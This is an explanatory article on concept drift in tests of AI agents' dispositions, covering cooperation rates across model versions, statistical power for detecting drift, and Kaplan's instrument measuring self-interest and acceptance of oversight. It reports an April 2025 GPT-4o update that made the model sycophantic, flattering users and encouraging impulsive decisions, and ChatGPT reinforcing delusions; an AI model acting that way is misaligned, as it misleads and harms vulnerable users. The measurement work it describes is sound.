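# Concept drift detection and continual revalidation of AI behavioral measures

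## What does it mean for a measure of an AI agent's behavior to go out of date?

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between something people can observe and something they want to predict from it. The term comes from machine learning, where programs such as spam filters and credit-scoring models lose accuracy when the world no longer resembles the data they learned from. Tests of AI agents' behavior have the same weakness. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that acts on someone's behalf by sending messages, using software tools or agreeing to terms. A company that tests an agent in March and relies on the result in October assumes that nothing important has changed. If something has, the result may be out of date even though the test was done correctly.

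### From a score to a prediction

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to negotiate supply contracts for its clients. Before deployment, the company's engineers have the agent play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Because the same two players play every round, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. The agent cooperates in 70% of games, and the company concludes that it will probably negotiate in good faith.

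The company is interested in a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), which proposes applying psychological measurement to AI, distinguishes dispositions from events. A single hallucination (a confident fabrication) is an event, while a tendency to hallucinate under specific conditions is a disposition. The games and their scoring rule make up a behavioral measure, a fixed procedure that turns an agent's responses into a number for a disposition.

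The company ultimately cares about the criterion, which is the conduct in deployment that the measure is meant to predict. The term comes from personnel psychology. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a chapter from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, lists absenteeism, turnover and job performance among the most common criteria. For the negotiating agent, a sensible criterion is whether it keeps the deals it makes. Predictive validity is how well scores on the measure predict the criterion observed later. For hiring tests, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), a set of US federal rules, describe evidence of predictive validity as data showing that the test predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of job performance.

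Validity applies to the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, rather than to the test alone, according to the professional standards for psychological testing quoted in the textbook chapter *Validity*. The same 70% could be good evidence about talks with long-standing suppliers but poor evidence about one-off sales to strangers.

### What drifts, formally

The standard definition of drift concerns two quantities together. Let X be what the engineers observe and Y what they want to predict. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, say that drift has occurred between times 0 and 1 if, for some X,

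P₀(X, Y) ≠ P₁(X, Y).

This joint probability is the product of P(X), how often each observation occurs, and P(Y | X), how likely each outcome is given that observation, and either factor can change.

Suppose the engineers run one test game on each client's brief before the agent negotiates on it. X is whether the agent cooperates in that game, and Y is whether it later keeps the deal.

| Situation | Cooperates in test, P(X) | Keeps deal after cooperating in test | Keeps deal after defecting in test | Deals kept overall, P(Y) |
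|---|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 70% | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Agent less cooperative | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Link weaker | 70% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Both changed | 90% | 80% | 30% | 75% |

If the agent only becomes less cooperative, the old score is wrong but the old rule for turning scores into forecasts still works. Someone who reruns the test and gets 50% can use the rule to forecast correctly that the agent keeps 65% of its deals. If the link between test scores and deal-keeping weakens, rerunning the test doesn't reveal the problem. The test still returns 70% and the rule still gives a forecast of 75%, but the agent keeps only 54% of its deals.

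The other two quantities determine P(Y), so a fall in the share of kept deals means that at least one of them has changed, but doesn't identify which. The share can also stay the same when both have changed, as in the last row.

Researchers call a change in P(Y | X) real drift, and a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y | X) alone virtual drift. Gama and colleagues illustrate the two with a person who reads real-estate news while looking for an apartment. If a new editor changes the writing style, articles about homes stay relevant, so the drift is virtual. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the same articles lose their relevance. This is real drift, and only real drift makes the old model of the reader obsolete. Many authors use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, while others, as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out, keep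 it for real drift and call virtual drift "data drift". The narrow sense is the useful one for a behavioral measure, where concept drift means a change in the relation between score and criterion.

Whether drift is virtual or real determines which check can detect it. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, note that virtual drift can be detected without labels, meaning known true outcomes, whereas detecting real drift typically requires them. For the negotiator, labels are records of which deals it kept. Re-measurement, running the same test again on the current agent, can reveal a change in P(X) without these records. Revalidation means showing again, with new outcomes, that the test predicts the criterion. It is slower and more expensive than re-measurement, but only revalidation directly tests P(Y | X).

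### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift can be sudden. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. The equivalent for the negotiator is a vendor that swaps the underlying model overnight. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines gradual drift as a change in which the old and new patterns coexist for a while and the new one becomes more and more common. This would happen if a vendor sent a growing share of requests to a new model version, and for some weeks clients would be dealing with two agents under one name. Many authors add incremental drift, a slow change through intermediate states, as when a sensor wears out. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, as holiday shopping does every year. Engineers compare new scores against a baseline of earlier ones, so if suppliers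 bargain harder each December, scores from June are a poor baseline for December.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) tried to define these labels formally and found that each depended on subjective thresholds and that they seemed to assume stable periods between drifts. The paper recommends measuring magnitude and duration instead. For someone deciding whether to re-test, "down from 70% to 58% over six weeks" is more useful than "gradual".

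### Four things that can change

A measure can go out of date because the agent itself changes. Its developer can retrain the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and its operator can rewrite the prompt, add tools, switch on memory or alter how much reasoning it does before it answers. If the agent's own tendencies change as a result, that is disposition drift. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a behavioral profile may shift while the public model name stays the same, and that an update can improve one tendency while worsening another, for instance by cutting hallucinations and raising refusals. The right first step is to measure again, but this is enough only if a score means the same thing for the altered agent as it did for the old one. That is a reasonable assumption after a light edit to the prompt, but not after a move to a different model family, because, as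 they explain, a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

The deployment setting can change while the agent stays the same. The company might move it from contracts worth thousands to contracts worth millions, or from suppliers to debtors. Re-measurement is then nearly useless, because the same agent will score about 70% again on the same test. If only the mix of familiar situations has shifted, say towards hard bargainers whom the validation already covered, engineers can reweight the old results. A new use requires revalidation. The testing standards require anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated to justify the new use and, if necessary, collect new evidence. The California State Personnel Board reproduces this passage in its selection manual.

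The test itself can also go out of date. If its items leak into training data, an agent can learn the expected answers, and its score goes up with no change in how it negotiates. If an AI judge grades the games and the operator replaces that judge, the score can change even though the agent plays as before. Rerunning the compromised test only reproduces the error. A replaced judge is easier to deal with, since engineers can have the old and new judges grade the same stored transcripts, and if the grades agree, the earlier validation still applies. Replacing leaked items makes the test partly new, so someone has to show that its scores still predict the criterion.

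Finally, the link between score and conduct can fail. A change in the agent, the setting or the test may break it, but it can also break when all three look the same as before. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026), which sorts drift by its cause, mentions a patient who builds up resistance to a drug, so that the same dose has less effect. In the negotiator's case, suppliers might learn to exploit its opening concessions until it starts walking away from deals. The paper also proves that if the mechanism producing the outcome changes, and the outcome does not affect the observed variables, then the relationship between those variables and the outcome, P(Y | X), changes while the distribution of the variables, P(X), does not. Re-measurement cannot reveal such a change, so revalidation is needed. Its cleanest form tests the old predictions against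 a time-lagged holdout, which is a set of outcomes from a later period that were kept out of the original validation.

A real shift in P(Y | X) can occur without any change in the agent. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mostly to severely ill patients. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed association between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment works on each patient as it did before. Similarly, high stakes could make the negotiator more likely both to defect in the test game and to break a deal. A change in the mix of stakes would then alter how well the test predicts, even if the agent stayed the same. The remedy would be to validate the test separately for high and low stakes, and retraining the agent would waste money.

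None of this establishes how many months a measure stays current. For hiring tests, the Uniform Guidelines say there are "no absolutes" in judging whether a validity study is still current, and that employers should consider how the study was done and what has changed in the job and the labor market. (The guidelines' future is uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing decades-old hiring guidance, but does not specify which document.) Research on drift does not provide a time limit either. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) observes that drift detection methods identify changes in data but leave open whether the evidence behind a decision is still sufficient afterwards.

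### Why an agent is a wider case than a classifier

Researchers developed drift detection around classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Engineers compare the classifier's predictions with the true answers once they arrive, and update the program if its errors increase. Between updates, the program stays the same while the world it operates in changes.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists what can drift in a deployed LLM besides the stream of prompts: the model, the system that retrieves documents for it, its tools, the feedback loop with users, and the policy that governs refusals. Xie also changes the unit of analysis to the interaction, which consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows. Each prompt may depend on everything that came before it. A thousand messages from one long negotiation therefore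 can't be treated as a thousand independent tests, and statistical guarantees that assume interchangeable observations may not hold for them.

Xie proposes scoring every completed interaction for some property of interest, such as safety or reliability, and watching the sequence of scores for a lasting departure from its usual pattern. An alarm could trigger recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature. Operators may also have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions. The article is a position piece and reports no experiments, but its list of what can change is hard to dispute, and a developer can make most of those changes without telling the customer.

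Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin build the same concern into their description of an agent. Their "Mindprint" is a versioned profile with eight dimensions, including calibration (whether expressed confidence matches accuracy), resistance to suggestion, and drift monitoring. Drift monitoring is an odd fit because it concerns the stability of the other dimensions over time and is not itself a disposition. Their "Validity Passport" is more practical. It ties each profile to a model version, tool configuration, memory policy, prompt regime and test version, and it records a drift status and an expiry date. Under this scheme, the negotiator's 70% would lapse as evidence when someone changed the negotiator's tools, even if the expiry date had not passed. Choosing that date is harder, for the reason the Uniform Guidelines give.

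### False alarms, missed changes and delay

Any method that watches for change can go wrong in two ways. The first is a false alarm, a signal of change when nothing relevant has changed. If the engineers replay 100 games every week, an unchanged agent can easily cooperate in 66 one week and 74 the next, and an overly sensitive rule will treat the difference as drift. A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how much apparent change is only noise. Each additional check is another chance for a false alarm, but an e-process, a running measure of evidence against "no change", allows checks at any time while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

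A missed change is the opposite error, in which the agent has drifted but the test raises no alarm. Small samples make this likely. A test's minimum detectable drift is the smallest change it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. If that minimum is a fall of 20 points, the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence against a fall of 10.

Detection delay is the time or the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues explain that a detector should be more accurate when it sees more data, but waiting for the data lengthens the delay, and the right balance depends on the application. A false alarm about the negotiator might lead the company to run an unnecessary validation study. If the alarm is late, the company keeps signing contracts based on a score that no longer holds. For a broken link, no algorithm can make the delay shorter than the time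 the outcomes take to arrive. Gama and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where lenders may wait a year to learn who went bankrupt. If the negotiator's contracts run for a year, it could take that long to find out whether the agent keeps them.

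## How much have AI models' dispositions changed from one version or month to the next?

Some dispositions have changed a great deal between consecutive versions of a model. In games that test cooperation, OpenAI's "mini" models went from cooperating 38.5% of the time to 6.3% in one version change, while Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over two. Across the same versions, the models' ability to coordinate with a partner hardly changed, and the average cooperation rate of Anthropic's larger models held steady. Evidence of change under a single model name is more limited and mixed. One version of ChatGPT reversed its behavior toward users with delusional ideas within two months, but two Claude models each gave almost the same answers to moral questions when asked again weeks later.

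### Cooperation from version to version

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from experimental economics, in 51,906 trials. Most trials lasted ten rounds. In each round, the prompt gave the rules, the total number of rounds and the history so far. It labeled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, so that words like "cooperate" could not influence the choice. Affonso calculated how often each model took the cooperative option, averaged over ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot.

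Affonso reports that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations. The sequence runs from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, which is three generations rather than four. It also switches partway through from mini models to the smaller, cheaper nano models, so part of the fall is due to a difference in size. The table below regroups the results by product line, one per row. The last column counts only the rounds after the opponent had cooperated.

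| Product line | Versions, oldest first | Cooperation rate (%) | Rate after opponent cooperated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI mini | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 50.3 → 38.5 → 6.3 | 67.2 → 62.9 → 10.5 |
| OpenAI nano | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 15.1 → 1.5 | 35.0 → 2.1 |
| OpenAI full-size | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 53.7 → 23.0 → 48.4 | 72.2 → 34.0 → 64.8 |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3 → 28.5 → 56.8 | 12.5 → 54.0 → 83.6 |
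| Google Pro | Gemini 3, 3.1 | 56.2 → 35.7 | 77.5 → 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5, 4.6 | 69.0 → 70.9 | 88.7 → 91.7 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6 | 70.4 → 71.5 | 90.4 → 92.8 |

Within the mini line, the fall is still 44 points. Almost three-quarters of it came between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, which OpenAI released about four months apart in 2025. The full-size models dropped 31 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3, then regained 25 with GPT-5.4. Google's Flash models rose, as Affonso's summary of the Google trend says, but the summary omits a fall of about 20 points in the Pro models between Gemini 3 and 3.1.

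In Affonso's paper, GPT-4o Mini defected 49.7% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 93.7%, a 1.9-fold increase. Affonso mistakenly writes that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. That figure is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate (50.3%) to GPT-5 Nano's (1.5%). Even the smaller increase would be a serious problem for a company that had chosen GPT-4o Mini because it cooperated.

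A subtler problem is that the models faced different opponents. Affonso ran two experiments and pooled them for the overall comparison. In one, 16 mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each combination had five trials. In the other, nine frontier models (the developers' most capable ones) played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. Most of the models return cooperation and punish defection, so their scores depend on their opponents.

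Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 70% of the time, and its cheaper Haiku models about 40%. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Claude Opus 4.6 faced a cooperative move 72% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 50% of the time. If both had faced cooperation half the time and reacted to it as they did in the experiment, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds and Haiku in about 37%, shrinking the gap from 32 points to 12. This adjustment is rough, because an opponent such as tit-for-tat reacts to the model's own earlier moves, but it leaves a much smaller gap for training or capability to explain.

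The comparisons over time are more reliable. Each row of the table draws on only one of the two experiments, so old and new versions faced the same kinds of opponents. The large changes also remain in the last column, which holds the opponent's previous move constant. When its partner has just cooperated, GPT-4.1 Mini usually cooperates too, but GPT-5 Mini rarely does.

Each frontier model played only 56 to 90 cooperation games, which limits what anyone can conclude about them. The difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is about 1 point, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 12. "Stable" here means that no very large change occurred over a single update. The drop and recovery in OpenAI's full-size models are too large to be due to chance. The fall in Google's Pro models is probably real, though it could be as small as 7 points.

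### Steady averages and hidden changes

A steady average can hide a change that matters to the user. A player can defect in the last round of a game without fear of punishment, and Affonso's prompts told the models which round was last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32.2% of final rounds and Sonnet 4.6 in 58.9%, although their overall cooperation rates differ by only 2 points. With about 90 games for each model, this 27-point gap is unlikely to be noise.

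Google's Pro models show the reverse. Their overall cooperation rate fell by 20 points between versions, but neither version ever cooperated in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated in 54.1% of games one round earlier.

Suppose the company from the previous section built its negotiating agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a cooperation rate of about 70%. After an update to Sonnet 4.6, the same test would again return about 70%, even though the agent might now behave better at the end of a business relationship, when no further contracts are likely. With a different model, that behavior could have worsened, and the test would not have detected that either.

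Skill at other kinds of games varied much less. In coordination games, where both players gain from matching each other's choices, all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85. Among OpenAI's eight models, whose cooperation rates run from 1.5% to 53.7%, the standard deviation of the coordination score was only 2% of its mean. Competitiveness scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.38 across all models, and 20 of the 25 had a risk-taking score below 0.09. These are differences between models, not changes over time, but if models of different ages all fall within a narrow band, no update can have moved them far.

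Affonso's results show that two tendencies of the same model can change very differently over time, so a steady score on one is poor evidence about the other. They don't show that skills stay stable while social dispositions drift, because reluctance to take risks is also a disposition, and it varied little.

### Moral judgments and the way models state them

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas, using 1.35 million requests. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. Huang asked the models to rate both courses on numerical scales and, separately, to answer yes-or-no questions about them.

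The ratings were fairly similar across models. For a typical pair of models or settings, one set of ratings accounted for 70% of the variation in the other. This figure somewhat overstates the similarity between models because it includes pairs in which the same model ran with different amounts of reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was a clear exception, ranking the dilemmas so differently that its ratings typically accounted for only 19% of the variation in another model's.

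The way models answered yes-or-no questions changed much more. Yes-no bias is the tendency to give the same answer to opposite questions, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". On Huang's scale, which runs from -1 to +1, where zero means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored -0.91 without extended reasoning. It tended strongly to answer "no" and, more weakly, to choose whichever option came last. Claude Sonnet 5 scored +0.07 under the same conditions, so the bias appears to have nearly disappeared.

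Huang's more detailed test shows that the newer model, Sonnet 5, had a different bias. When the answers were labeled A and B instead of "yes" and "no", Sonnet 5 still leaned toward whichever answer meant agreement, with a score of +0.26, while Sonnet 4.5 had almost no such bias, at +0.04. Tracking only the simple comparison between opposite questions would have shown an improvement and missed the new problem.

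A model's measured preference for agreement also depends on how the test words its questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the strongest preference Huang measured, at +0.42. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, the preference fell to +0.13, which Huang couldn't distinguish from zero. A team that changes both the model and the wording between two tests can't attribute a difference of this size to the model.

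### Change under an unchanged name

Comparing versions is straightforward because the user knows that the model is different. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT's behavior also changes while the model's name stays the same. In 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT, another language model, Kimi K2, played users who showed signs of mania or believed in conspiracies. Graders counted ChatGPT's harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion or flattering the user, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and weighted each instance by its strength.

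In early October 2025, the researchers ran 14 such conversations with ChatGPT-5 through its API, which lets software send requests directly to the model. They compared the results with mid-August conversations from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, that started from the same 14 prompts. Harmful behaviors outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had reversed to a similar margin in favor of helpful behaviors.

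ChatGPT-4o serves as a control because it went through the same procedure on both occasions, and its scores stayed roughly level. A change in the simulated user or in the grading would probably have affected both models, so ChatGPT-5 itself most likely changed. The exact ratio is less certain. GPT-5 graded the conversations for this comparison, but human assistants who graded the October conversations found only about 2.6 times as much helpful behavior as harmful. Nobody repeated the August test within August, so the study has no null test to show how much scores vary when the model stays the same. Noise is unlikely to explain a reversal this large, but a change of 20% or 30% would have been impossible to interpret.

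The researchers sent their requests to "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI says points to whichever snapshot of GPT-5 ChatGPT is using at the time, so the model can change while the name stays the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou had already drawn attention to this problem in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, which Kirgis and colleagues cite when they warn that many updates happen silently.

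Behavior also differed by channel. In October, ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the ChatGPT website, with harmful-behavior scores of 12.7 and 7.4 per turn. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. Someone who took a baseline through the API and later tested the website could mistake the difference between channels for drift.

During the rewording experiment, Huang sent some prompts to three models again with the wording unchanged. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. For these models and questions, a test result would have lasted at least that long. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that benchmarking models for safety is "practically for naught" because the model on sale the next day may behave differently.

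GPT-5.6-Luna repeated its earlier answer only 85.6% of the time after gaps of 3 to 14 days. The changes probably reflect randomness rather than drift, because Huang used a setting that makes models choose partly at random among likely answers. Luna's average moral position moved by only 0.001 on a scale from -1 to +1, so the changed answers cancelled out. Agreement also did not decline with time. It was 82.5% for a small set of prompts repeated after about three days and 85.7% for those repeated after about two weeks.

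Huang found some change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 while its identifier stayed the same. Huang repeated questions after seven weeks and estimated that the passage of time had shifted the model's preference for the first option on the page by 0.09, where 1 would be the strongest possible preference. The estimate is based on 11 matched groups of answers, and Huang presents it as a description rather than a firm finding. A shift in preference for the first option doesn't suggest that the model's moral views changed, but it could alter the score on a multiple-choice test.

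Changing a model's settings can affect its dispositions more than the passage of weeks does. When Huang raised the amount of reasoning requested from Luna from "none" to "high", Luna's average position on the yes-or-no questions moved by 0.21 toward breaking a rule for the greater good. The model's name stayed the same, so an operator who recorded model versions but not reasoning settings could not explain the change.

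### An update that passed its tests

The fastest documented change took a few days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

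OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before release. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went ahead because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

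Besides being incomplete, the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well on it.

OpenAI published no figure for how much more sycophantic GPT-4o became, so nobody can compare the change with those that Affonso measured. According to OpenAI's account, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024, all under the same name, and each could have changed its behavior in a similar way. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavioral problems as grounds for delaying one.

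Later evidence suggests that a developer can reduce sycophancy when it tries. Kirgis and colleagues tested two models on the ChatGPT website and gave ChatGPT-4o a sycophancy score of 1.66 per turn and ChatGPT-5 a score of 0.78. The gap was larger for reinforcement of delusions, where ChatGPT-4o scored 3.57 and ChatGPT-5 scored 1.06. These scores compare two models in the same month and come from only 14 conversations with each.

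### Could anyone have predicted the changes?

Newer models are generally more capable, but cooperation fell in OpenAI's mini line and rose in Google's Flash line, so gains in capability would not have predicted the direction of change. Scores on the skill-based games would not have predicted it either, because they hardly varied. More reasoning also doesn't explain the pattern, since turning on extended thinking changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 2 points or less in Affonso's tests.

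Past trends were also unreliable predictors. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's full-size models fell from 53.7% to 23.0%, then more than doubled in the next version. Google's rising Flash scores did not predict the fall in its Pro models' scores. Huang found that neither a model's release date nor its size predicted its pattern of yes-no biases. However, in a study of how tag questions, such as "right?", affect sycophancy, Parikh (2026) reported a trend across generations, so some tendencies may be more regular than others.

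Knowing a model's developer helps predict its cooperation in one case, Anthropic, whose four frontier models lie within 2.5 points of each other. OpenAI's models range over 52 points and Google's over 48, although Affonso calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation. In a separate analysis of the models' written reasoning, Affonso found that models from the same developer resembled each other more than they resembled the rest, but this pattern disappeared when Anthropic was excluded.

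Release notes may not reliably predict how a model's dispositions will change. Affonso says that announced changes to training would not have predicted the shifts in cooperation, but the study doesn't systematically compare announcements with results. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update is better evidence. The company admits that it didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes said too little about what had changed. OpenAI misjudged the effects even though it knew everything that went into the update, so a customer who had only the release notes would probably not have predicted them any better.

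Companies can also announce changes after making them. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 had become more cautious with delusional users by early October 2025. On October 14, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, which is consistent with the direction of the change.

For the company with the negotiating agent, these results support tying each score to a model version and its settings, as the Validity Passport does. The newest models Affonso tested date from the first months of 2026, and their cooperation rates can't be assumed to hold for their successors. Only rerunning the games showed that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's full-size models had moved 31 points between one version and the next, then 25 points in the opposite direction with the version after that.

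## How small a change in disposition can a test detect?

The smallest change a test can detect depends mostly on how many independent observations it collects. If engineers have a negotiating agent play 100 games in March and 100 in October, they will usually detect a fall in cooperation from 70% to about 51%, but they will miss a fall to 60% about two times in three. With 353 games in each month, they will detect the fall to 60% about four times in five.

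A test's settings can affect what it detects more than its size does. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model on mostly harmful advice and compared it with a version trained on correct advice. The model trained on harmful advice gave 30 percentage points fewer acceptable answers when it answered directly, but only about 1 point fewer when it reasoned first.

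### How many games the negotiator needs

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the agent's long-run rate. For a rate p and n independent games, it is √(p(1−p)/n), or 4.6 points for 100 games at 70%. The difference between scores from two dates includes the chance error of both, so its standard error is about 6.5 points. An unchanged agent would show a gap of 8 points or more in over a fifth of such comparisons, so a drop from 74 games to 66 is very weak evidence of drift.

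The usual test at the 5% level detects a change only when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change is exactly that large, the test misses it about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, turns this reasoning into a formula for planning a test. For two separate sets of games, the number needed on each date is

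n = 2.8² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 70% to 60%, this formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 games per date. For a fall to 65%, it gives about 1,372, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number of games needed. A company that considers a missed change worse than a false alarm might want a 90% chance of detecting the fall to 60%, which takes about 473 games per date.

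Which of these tests the company should run depends on how large a fall in kept deals it can accept, which statistics alone can't determine. Using the first section's figures, kept deals fall 5 points for each 10-point fall in cooperation, as long as the relationship between test results and conduct hasn't changed. A company that could not accept even a 2.5-point fall in kept deals would need the 1,372-game test.

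One way to reduce the number of games needed in later tests is to play more at the start. With a baseline of 2,000 games, about 205 new ones are enough to detect a fall to 60%, and the company can reuse the baseline each time. But any chance error in the baseline will affect every later comparison.

The other is pairing. Suppose each game starts from a different client brief, and some briefs invite cooperation more than others. If the engineers reuse the same briefs and compare the results brief by brief, those differences largely cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on standard benchmarks and found that pairing typically cuts the variance about in half, which would also halve the number of games needed. Pairing isn't possible if every game starts from the same prompt.

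Wang gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions. Two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance if the analysis uses one answer per question and doesn't pair the models' results by question. Pairing the results and averaging many answers per question lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times these figures.

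### Why ten rounds are not ten observations

The choices within a game depend on each other, so 36 games of ten rounds each may not be enough to detect a 10-point fall, even if 360 independent choices would be. If the opponent defects early, for example, the agent may retaliate until the end, and its repeated defections then all stem from the same dispute.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such dependence multiplies the variance. For m rounds per game and a correlation of ρ between rounds of the same game, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten rounds and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so ten rounds provide as much information as 1.8 independent observations. The 360 choices provide as much as about 65 independent ones, so the smallest fall the engineers can reliably detect is about 23 points. To detect a 10-point fall in the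 share of cooperative rounds, they need about 194 games.

Design effects in real tests can be larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, repeated each task 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. With a design effect of 12.4, 13 repeats provide hardly more information than one. Miller found that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the naive analysis overstated the amount of evidence about ninefold. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes this correction and calculates how many items a test needs.

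Asking each question several times helps when most of the noise comes from the model's own randomness. Miller calculates that in a hypothetical test with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats lower it only slightly, because the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions.

### How much an unchanged model varies

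Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts repeatedly to two small models. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick the likeliest word and so repeat itself exactly, the number of different answers was still 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every answer was new.

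Nicholson calls this variability "baseline behavioural drift", but "noise" is a better word because the models had not changed. The figures count any difference in wording, and an agent can accept an offer in many different phrasings while cooperating every time. They show that a test shouldn't expect an unchanged agent to repeat itself exactly, but they don't measure how much a disposition score varies.

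Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a mistake, as Miller warns, because it changes the behavior under study. An agent that cooperates 70% of the time in a given situation might always cooperate at temperature 0. The score would vary less, but it would no longer describe the agent that clients use.

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan set out to build a test of disposition drift with a stated precision. The test starts from stems, questions that are each designed to reveal one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being shut down by its operator. Another language model writes six paraphrases of each stem. Thirty stems, which yield 180 questions, measure self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources, access or autonomy than its task requires. Another 180 questions measure acceptance of human oversight. A third set has 35 harmful requests without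 paraphrases.

A separate model, which Kaplan calls the classifier, sorts each reply into a category. On self-interest, only a reply that declines the extra resource counts as aligned, so a hedged reply does not. Kaplan then pairs the two versions' answers to each question. To estimate the uncertainty, Kaplan resamples whole stems 10,000 times, so that six paraphrases of one idea don't count as six pieces of evidence.

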